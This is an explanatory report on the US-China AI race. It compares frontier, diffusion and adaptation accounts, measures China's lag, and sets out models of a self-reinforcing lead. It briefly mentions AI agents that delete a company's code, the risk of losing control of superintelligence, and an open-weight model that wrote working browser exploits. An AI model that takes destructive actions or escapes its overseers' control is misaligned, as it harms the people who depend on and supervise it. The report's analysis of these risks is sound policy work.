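# Does building advanced AI first give a country a lasting advantage, or does coping with the disruption matter more?

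## Three accounts of what wins the AI race

The "AI race" is the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, to gain wealth and power from artificial intelligence. Politicians and company executives disagree about what a country has to do to win. Many think the winner will be whoever builds the most capable AI first. Others think it will be the country that puts AI to work fastest throughout its economy, even if someone else invented it. A smaller group thinks the outcome depends mostly on how well a society copes with the disruption, meaning lost jobs and income, accidents, misuse, and the political reaction to all of these.

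These can be called the frontier, diffusion and adaptation accounts. A government that believed only the frontier account would spend heavily on chips and data centers and guard its laboratories against spies. One that believed only the diffusion account would teach nurses and machinists to use existing models. One convinced by the adaptation account would put unemployment insurance and emergency planning first. In practice people conflate the three, sometimes within a single document.

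### Building the best AI first

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A country's *lead* is the time a follower needs to reach what the leader can do now, usually measured in months. People who talk about a race often have a more distant goal in mind, either *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work, or *superintelligence*, which far exceeds them. In Chivvis and Kahl's *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), a podcast interview, the Stanford professor and former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl reserves AGI for models as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of tasks. Mitre and Predd, at the American research organization RAND, use the term for both human-level and superhuman ability in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. Two people can therefore agree that the first country to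 reach AGI wins but mean different levels of ability.

American officials have described the stakes of the race as very high. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. He added that the large American defense budget would not protect the country in that case. In July 2025, the White House had published *America's AI Action Plan*, a strategy for what it called a race to global dominance. In the plan's introduction, the administration compared the contest to the space race that the United States won against the Soviet Union (abridged reprint with comments in *Noteworthy*, 2025, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank).

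The most complete argument for the importance of being first is what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its holders expect AI systems to take over most of the research that improves AI. Human researchers would then no longer limit the pace of progress, and the country with the best systems would improve them fastest, so even a small lead would grow. The leader would then use its systems to develop weapons, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's ability to strike back or defenses that stop its nuclear missiles. This would give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination.

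That argument works only if each of its separate claims holds. It also assumes, though politicians rarely say so, that whoever builds a superintelligence can control it. Amadori and colleagues describe another camp that accepts most of the argument but rejects this assumption, and expects humanity to lose control and nobody to win. A further camp expects AI to replace a great deal of human work without overturning the military balance. Its members think an early lead is worth having but not decisive. Amadori and colleagues also note that a state that "wins" might not stay stable at home, which partly supports the adaptation account.

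Critics of the frontier account often object that the AI race has no finish line. Contributors to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that AI has no equivalent of the space race's flag on the Moon. Kahl's *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, disputed the idea of a single finish line and a single victor. CNAS (2026) raised the possibility that the arrival of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case nobody could say who got there first. These objections weaken the race metaphor more than the argument behind it. The dominance doctrine requires only some point after which a lead reinforces itself, and a country could pass that point without noticing.

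### Spreading AI through the economy

Proponents of the diffusion account see AI as a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, has uses in many sectors and leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and Kahl compares AI to it. If the comparison holds, the country that first builds advanced AI gains less than the country that reorganizes its economy to use it, as factories were rewired to use electricity.

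Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, is the best-known proponent of this view. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), he argues that Americans are training for a sprint to AGI when the real race is a marathon of diffusion. He bases this argument on the history of earlier industrial revolutions. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* similarly argues that an American model beating a Chinese one on tests does not by itself win anything, because the larger benefits go to countries that put inventions into widespread use.

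People use the word *diffusion* for two processes. Diffusion at home is the spread of AI through a country's own firms, schools and government offices, and Ding's marathon is about this kind. Diffusion abroad is the spread of AI to other countries, which can help or hurt the country where the technology began. When a Nigerian ministry runs its services on American models in American data centers, the United States gains a customer and some influence. When a Chinese laboratory reproduces an American laboratory's work, the United States loses part of its lead. American policy has tried to encourage the first kind of spread abroad and limit the second.

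People who accept the diffusion account can still disagree about who is ahead. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China is far from being a science and technology superpower when judged by its diffusion capacity rather than its inventions. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, cite Ding's book with approval but conclude that China may be years ahead in deployment. They differ partly because they wrote three years apart, and probably also because they looked at different evidence, since Klaassen and McDonald rely heavily on ports, power grids and factory robots.

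The diffusion account also depends on no country being able to win the contest early by taking the lead in AI. If such a lead does widen by itself, a country with highly trained nurses and machinists could lose before the gains from using AI arrive. Supporters of the diffusion account reply that models close to the frontier are good enough for most industrial work, so a follower loses little by waiting a few months. Klaassen and McDonald allow an exception for some military uses, where milliseconds may decide the outcome. That is a large exception, because the frontier account is mostly about military advantage.

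The White House combined these accounts in its action plan. It promised global dominance, but wrote that slow adoption, especially in large, established organizations, is the obstacle to realizing AI's potential, and that growth comes from the uses of a technology. It also promised that workers would share in the gains.

### Absorbing the disruption

*Adaptation* is what a society does to absorb a new technology's changes to work, income and institutions without political or institutional breakdown. Michael Mazarr's *A New Age of Nations* (RAND, 2026) argues that success in the AI era is a social challenge more than a technical one. Jeremy Shapiro's *The Next Great Transformation*, in The Ideas Letter, reaches a related conclusion, drawing on the economic historian Karl Polanyi's idea that economic orders do not last if they fail to protect people from dislocation.

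*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) gives the clearest account of the mechanism. Brian Jackson, a RAND scientist, argues that advanced AI brings a country benefits over time rather than all at once, along with continuing harms such as agents that delete a company's code, leaks of sensitive data, outages, and violence by displaced workers. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of the "normal accident," a failure that safety devices cannot rule out because the parts of a complex system interact in ways nobody foresees, and AI agents are deployed in such systems. A country's gain over the years is the benefits minus the harms, so a latecomer can overtake a pioneer by losing less to accidents and unrest.

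Jackson acknowledges that the argument is conditional. It rests on hypothetical futures between utopia and catastrophe, all of which assume sizable benefits and differ only in how much damage AI does. Jackson does not estimate how likely any of them is. Good management at home also does not fully protect a country, since damage from careless deployment elsewhere can spread across borders through supply chains and shared software. And a country that avoids disruption by hardly using AI gains little from it.

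The adaptation account overlaps with the diffusion account, which may be why people rarely separate them. Klaassen and McDonald link the two through trust. They argue that people who think AI will take their jobs resist using it, and they report survey results in which 72 percent of people in China said they trust AI, against 32 percent in the United States. But a country can succeed at one and fail at the other. It could automate its offices in three years and then elect a government that bans half of what it has installed, or it could have generous welfare and calm politics but barely use AI. Even developing frontier AI depends on some public consent, as President Trump acknowledged in late August 2026 when he warned that the backlash against data centers could give China the upper hand.

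### What "lasting" and "national advantage" can mean

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a lasting advantage. Suppose one country stays six months ahead forever. If both economies grow by 4 percent a year and the follower reaches every stage half a year late, the follower is about 2 percent poorer at any moment. If AI pushed growth to 30 percent a year, the same lag would leave it about 12 percent poorer. The lead could make no military difference for decades, then decide a war that broke out while the leader had a weapon the follower could not yet counter.

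In another account, a country wins by gaining influence. David Sacks, as the White House's AI adviser, defined victory by market share: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." The *tech stack* is the whole set of chips, data centers and models that an AI service runs on. This kind of advantage could outlast the technical lead that produced it, because a country that has built its hospitals and tax offices around one supplier cannot switch quickly. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* contrasts this platform competition, which has no end and is decided by adoption, with the race to top a benchmark, where the lead changes monthly and brings no lasting advantage.

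The accounts also differ on timing. Holders of the dominance doctrine expect the race to be decided within years. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, expect AI to separate strong nations from weak ones through productivity and growth, and they warn that this may take longer than enthusiasts claim. So a clear lead in 2028 might not show which country will be ahead in 2045.

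Kahl describes competition as a contest for relative position, with no agreement in Washington on where it should end. By that measure, a country loses if its rival grows faster, even if its own people get richer. Average gains can also hide losses within a country. Jackson sets the distribution of gains aside to keep the scenarios simple, but concedes that the benefits of AI may go to one part of a population while another part bears the costs. A strong believer in the adaptation account would say that the trouble starts with this uneven split.

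### Five races

One way to clarify the debate is to treat the AI race as several races. In 2025, Kahl and Mitre identified five in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Joel Predd of RAND drew similar distinctions that year, and Jackson later combined the two versions into a "pentathlon."

| Race | What a country gains by doing well | Kahl and Mitre's view of the two countries in 2025 |
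|---|---|---|
| Building AGI | The most capable models | The United States leads by months, and the lead is fragile |
| Economic adoption | Higher productivity, if it can manage the disruption | American firms excel in software; China leads in manufacturing and industrial robots |
| The global AI ecosystem | Revenue and influence abroad | American investment favors rich partners; China courts poorer countries with subsidized, "good enough" systems |
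| Military and intelligence use | Better weapons, faster decisions | Slow procurement holds the United States back; China moves commercial technology into its military more easily |
| Avoiding disaster | Escape from a catastrophe that would hurt everyone | Competition tempts both to cut corners on safety |

Under this scheme, more than one country can win. Kahl describes a possible future in which American companies supply most of the world's AI as a service while China dominates the use of AI to make physical goods, much as the two countries now divide finance and manufacturing. But the races affect one another. Sales abroad help pay for the next generation of models, and rushing to build AGI makes disaster more likely.

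The five races do not correspond one to one with the three accounts. The frontier account has its own race, but diffusion at home and adaptation share one, because Kahl and Mitre define economic adoption as integrating AI "while managing disruptions." That definition makes it easy to treat the disruption as a secondary concern. Jackson wants to give it more weight, arguing that resilience to AI's damage helps a country in all five races. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would also object to the scheme, but because a country with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate the results of the remaining races.

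Avoiding disaster differs from the other two accounts because no country can achieve it at a rival's expense. Even Bessent, who has warned in dire terms about a Chinese victory, has defended a formal dialogue with China on superintelligence. According to Mint's *US-China AI Dialogue*, Bessent argued that the two governments need to cooperate to prevent technological risks and misunderstandings while they go on competing.

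## How quickly rivals close a lead in AI

Since 2023, American companies have built every model at the frontier, and Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated this lag from data through December 2025. The lag ranged from four to fourteen months. China has repeatedly matched recent American models, but by this measure it has never taken the lead. Any explanation has to cover both how China stays so close with far fewer chips and why it has not drawn level.

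### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests, or benchmarks, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this index, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Dividing the gap between two models by the number of points the best score gains each year gives the lag in years. At the recent pace of about 14 points a year, a model 7 points behind is about six months behind.

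The conversion works fairly well on real models. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 154, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 145. The gap of almost 9 points converts to about seven and a half months. But Epoch AI's confidence interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 140 to 153, a range equal to nearly a year of progress, so the estimated lag between any two models is rough.

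The formula also assumes steady progress, but models arrive in jumps. Epoch AI has compared closed models, which run only on their developers' servers, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been 8 points behind on average. The formula would convert that gap into a lag of almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured four. This can happen if the leader releases a model that scores 150 in January and another that scores 158 in May, and the follower releases a model that scores 150 the next day. The follower is then 8 points behind, but it reached 150 only four months after the leader did.

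By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual statistical report, found that the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026, and that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Rogelberg (2026) noted in Fortune that this gap is in scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model.

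A percentage means little on this scale. Arena scores resemble chess ratings, whose zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences matter. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every score, the same 39-point gap would become 8 percent. By the chess formula, a 39-point gap means that people would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Stanford's small gap and Epoch AI's seven-month lag can both be right, because two models can be almost equally pleasant to chat with and still differ a great deal on long software tasks. Epoch AI's own index also makes the countries look close in percentage terms, since 145 is only 6 percent below 154.

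People draw large conclusions from percentage gaps. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that governments gain nothing by giving up safety rules for speed, since leads disappear within months. His main evidence is that the US-China gap fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The argument may be sound, but Epoch AI's measure did not show the lead disappearing. Percentage gaps can also shrink because a benchmark has a maximum score. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported an analysis in which the gap on the benchmark LiveBench had shrunk from 15 percent earlier in 2026. LiveBench scores cannot go above 100, which pushes the best models' scores closer together. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4, so DeepSeek's still missed about 14 percent more marks than Anthropic's.

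Estimates of a lead also depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes many laboratories buying training data for the benchmarks on which they trail. An American government test center judged the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro to be level with GPT-5, which was eight months older, and reported a widening gap. The Decoder countered that an independent index showed a roughly constant gap, and suspected the center of having a political agenda.

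How close a rival appears can depend on when it is measured, even on the same test. In July 2026 the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked third in the world. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth place, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" that China lagged the US by six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But a joint US-UK government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in New York.

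The gap between a leader and a follower is smallest on the day the follower releases a model and then grows until its next release, so claims that China has caught up or fallen hopelessly behind often rest on a convenient choice of date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis' index against Fable's 65, although Artificial Analysis had also changed its method. The article cites an Epoch AI estimate that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which is close to the average lag since 2023.

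### How followers catch up

Published methods are the easiest for rivals to copy. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public 2017 paper. Even when a company keeps its method secret, rivals learn that the result is possible. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that a model could learn to reason at length before answering, but it withheld the details. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model, and published an explanation of how it was trained.

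Followers can also learn from the leader's products through *distillation*, which means sending a stronger model a very large number of questions and training their own model to imitate its answers. This gives them, at low cost, some of what the leader learned through expensive trial and error. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressive distillation. China's embassy called similar accusations against the Chinese developer Moonshot entirely unfounded.

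It is hard to establish how much distillation contributes. Heffernan cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the American lead is about 6.5 months. The institute estimates that American laboratories use about 16 times as much compute for training as Chinese ones, which would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. But more efficient training methods would also narrow the gap, and Chinese laboratories short of chips have had good reason to develop them.

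Open-weight models let most countries stay close behind the leaders without developing models of their own. A Brazilian ministry, for example, can download a Chinese model that is some months behind the frontier. But it needs enough chips to run the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 35 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Open-weight models also spread dangerous abilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment in which GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

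Some AI know-how spreads when researchers change countries. Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot, and Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, both returned to China from the United States. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that such cases are exceptions. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. These figures are evidence against a general brain drain, but they may understate how much know-how moves, because a laboratory may need only one person who knows which approach worked.

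A rival could close the gap overnight by stealing a model's weights, its trained parameters. The weights are a very large file, and a thief with enough chips to run the model would have the leader's abilities without paying for the training. Abiri cites *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, to illustrate how leaked weights could wipe out a leader's safety advantage. But the thief would not learn from the weights how to build the next model, so the gap would reopen unless the thief also stole the methods or stole the next model's weights too.

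Followers also benefit from waiting, because a given level of AI performance keeps getting cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that its price is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Training gets cheaper too, as chips improve and developers get more out of each calculation.

Cheaper training spreads existing AI capabilities to more developers, but followers don't necessarily catch up, because the richest developer still gets new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of cheaper training. The *access effect* is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The *performance effect* is that everyone can train a better model for the same money. If the cost of any training result fell tenfold, a university with $10 million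 could build what used to cost $100 million, while a company with $1 billion could build what used to cost $10 billion, which nobody had built before.

This helps explain why the lag has lasted so long. It also means the value of a lead depends on the task. If a task has a fixed threshold, such as breaking into one particular version of a browser, the leader has only a few months before others can do it too. A lead stays valuable for as long as it lasts when the task is to outdo an opponent who is also improving.

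### What holds followers back

The largest obstacle for rivals is *compute*, the computing capacity used to train and run models. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. They also report that new capacity is doubling every nine months. At that pace, a sevenfold increase, roughly the gap between the two countries, takes a little over two years. Chinese models are much less than two years behind, probably in large part because of imitation and efficient training. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, and those chips are not counted in China's share.

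Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on November 6, estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that the site has computing power equal to 81,000 H100 chips, which should rise to 141,000 in early 2028. Today's figure is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, according to *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* from the Spanish technology site Xataka. Horinger is also a small part of China's total compute, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips China uses abroad, with stated confidence only to within a factor of ten.

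The main limit on Chinese data centers is chips rather than electricity, and especially the fast memory that advanced AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will make for it in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Chinese chips also come with less reliable software, so Epoch AI expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them.

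American export controls are meant to stop rivals from closing the lead. They bar China from buying the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, but Chinese companies have gotten around the controls by smuggling chips and by renting them abroad. Stewart points to trade data suggesting that $3 billion worth of chips reached China through Malaysia. By renting, a company in Beijing can train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data center without importing any. The White House has alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

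A US rule on renting computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026). Early reports collected by Tom's Hardware suggest that tighter restrictions are having some effect. Z.ai has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to chips, and data centers in the region have spare capacity. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. It is too early to check this, because any model the new rule delays would not have been due for some time.

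Analysts disagree about how much the chip export controls achieve. CFR argued for keeping them, saying that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, whose figures Mint reported, thinks that China's progress without the best chips casts doubt on long-term American supremacy. Both views could be right, since the controls could be delaying China by several months without stopping it from following.

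A leader can also give its rivals less to copy. It can keep its model's weights on its own servers, so that rivals see only the model's output, and it can hide the model's written reasoning. Good security against hackers and disloyal employees protects the weights and the methods. Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with such measures. Anthropic has argued that if the United States and its allies stopped both distillation and evasion of the chip controls, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in this claim because it competes with the companies those measures would hurt, but its lower figure is close to the Institute for Progress's 13 months.

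Outside rivals cannot distill a model that has not been released. Public rankings also leave out unreleased models, so they understate the lead of a country whose laboratories hold back their best work. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which could restore some of the lead. But holding back a model leaves its developer with less money to build the next one and keeps the country's own firms and agencies from using it.

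### When a leader slows down

The size of the lead also limits how much the leader can slow down for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. Taken literally, this means a seven-month lead would allow a pause of at most seven months.

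Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, uses a mathematical model to show that the pause could be longer. In the model the follower's progress each month has two parts:

follower's progress = its own research + *d* × (leader's level − follower's level)

The second part is imitation, which closes a share *d* of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less left to copy. In Gan's baseline, *d* is about 0.106, so imitation alone would then halve the gap every six and a half months but never quite close it. The follower therefore has to close the rest through its own research.

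In the baseline of Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped. Both numbers are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Fitting the model to them implies that imitation supplies about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. If the follower has as much compute as the leader, its catch-up time falls from twelve months to 4.4. These results are not a forecast for China, but they suggest that a leader can pause for longer if chip controls limit its rival's compute.

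A partial slowdown by one company is a much smaller step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments in the meantime, and nothing obliged its American competitors to wait. The AI Futures Project (December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 1 percent of a seven-month lead, so such a delay gives China very little, and by the same estimate it adds little time for safety work.

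A longer pause would need some agreement on how large a lead is enough. Qian, who works on AI policy at the research center GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt comfortable slowing down. No one had a clear answer. Qian inferred from the policies they favored that they wanted as large a lead as possible, a standard under which no lead is ever large enough to slow down for safety.

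## When a lead in AI could widen by itself

American AI models have stayed about seven months ahead of Chinese ones since 2023. For most of that time, people did nearly all the research that improved the models. The strongest argument that building advanced AI first gives a lasting advantage starts from the possibility that AI will do this research itself. The country with the best AI would then also have the best automated researchers, and it could use them to increase its lead.

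A lead could also widen by itself through money. A country with better AI earns more, buys more chips, uses AI more widely and learns from using it. Either process widens a lead only if the leader improves faster than rivals can copy its advances.

### How AI could speed up AI research

An *intelligence explosion* is rapid progress in which AI improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Researchers now treat an explosion as a possibility that depends on measurable conditions. Many focus on software, meaning the data, code and training methods that get more out of existing chips. A company can use better software almost immediately, while a new chip factory takes years to build.

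In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the conditions for a software-only explosion. AI has to take over essentially all the work of AI research, so that better software also means more researchers. If an advance halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, the same data center can run twice as many. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's present chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

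The workforce also has to grow faster than the research gets harder. People find the easy ideas first, so each doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the one before. Researchers measure this balance with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to do it, so the pace stays steady. If *r* is 0.7, the work grows 2.7-fold while the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before and progress slows. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 11 percent less time than the one before, and if it is 1.9, 28 percent less.

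Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed in this range and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half of full automation. They stress that the data are limited. The range also leaves the speed-up uncertain, since progress would accelerate far more quickly at 1.9 than at 1.2.

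Other bottlenecks could well slow this down. Researchers need compute to run experiments that test their ideas. It is unclear whether these experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, but if they do, the limited evidence suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible. Training runs can also take three months or more, and the next model can't be ready until they finish, however clever the AI is. Finally, some research tasks may be hard to automate. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research could never go more than ten times as fast.

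A shortage of compute would slow every country, but probably not equally. The United States has several times as much compute as China, so it could run many more automated researchers and experiments.

Full automation may not be necessary for progress to start feeding on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look for the point at which AI progress would speed up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stayed fixed. Their basic condition is:

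direct effect + (effect of efficiency on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1 percent. The direct effect is how much an improvement in software efficiency by itself speeds up further improvements. In most industries the equivalent figure is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Suppose it is 0.4, and the two effects in brackets are 0.5 and 0.8. The total is 0.4 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.8, which is below 1, so progress slows down. If AI became more useful in research and the second effect in brackets rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

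Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration in AI progress sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 percent since the arrival of coding agents, which write and run code on their own. Over 14 points, about a year's progress at the recent pace, 9 percent compounds to a productivity gain of 3.3 times, and 15 percent to about seven times. The feedback from better AI to faster AI research is therefore substantial but well short of the threshold. They think it has been getting stronger, and they do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

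### What AI contributes to research in 2026

Much of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI.

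Such estimates are weak evidence. The 9 percent estimate rests on reported gains in engineers' output, so the true feedback could be weaker. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. But METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could speed up considerably before AI does all of it.

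Tests with a fixed goal are more informative. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup was about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

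The work left for people is mostly judging what to work on. To test Claude's judgment, Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the suggestion to what the researcher had done 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test favored Claude because Anthropic had deliberately chosen moments when people went wrong, but the improvement over five months is still informative.

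Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. They also report that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include people at OpenAI and Anthropic and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, judge that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably approaching it.

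Suppose AI does cross the threshold, and the two countries go through the explosion seven months apart. At ten times today's pace, the leader would make nearly six years' worth of today's progress in those seven months. The follower would still be seven months behind, but the gap in ability would be far wider. The follower would also find it harder to copy the leader, because companies use their best research systems internally before releasing them.

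The gap may not last. If the explosion hit a limit, such as a shortage of compute or good ideas, the follower could reach the same limit seven months later. An explosion therefore gives the leader a lasting advantage only if progress keeps accelerating, or if the leader uses its temporary superiority to do something the follower cannot undo. That could be a military move, or economic growth that keeps compounding after AI progress has slowed.

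### A model of a lead that feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma combines research, use and investment in one mathematical model. He uses the title term for an economic lead that widens through its own feedback until the follower cannot catch up. The term does not imply that the leader could or would coerce anyone.

The model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower, each a country or bloc. Sytsma expresses each gap as a logarithm, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

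| Symbol | Meaning | Values Sytsma tried |
|---|---|---|
| Δx | Technology gap: how much more the leader gets out of each unit of human or AI labor | Calculated |
| Δz | Deployment gap: how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy | Calculated |
| Δh | Hardware gap: how much more AI the leader's chips and data centers can run | Calculated |
| λx | How fast the technology gap shrinks through copying (negative) or grows by itself (positive) | −0.30 to 0.50 |
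| λz | How fast the deployment gap shrinks as the leader's market saturates and the follower adopts AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap shrinks as the follower builds its own | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning: how much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Uptake: how much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | Reinvestment: how much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

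At the start, the leader gets a temporary head start in all three areas. Once that has faded, and if both sides have enough chips, two equations describe what happens:

yearly change in Δx = λx × Δx + β × Δz

yearly change in Δz = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

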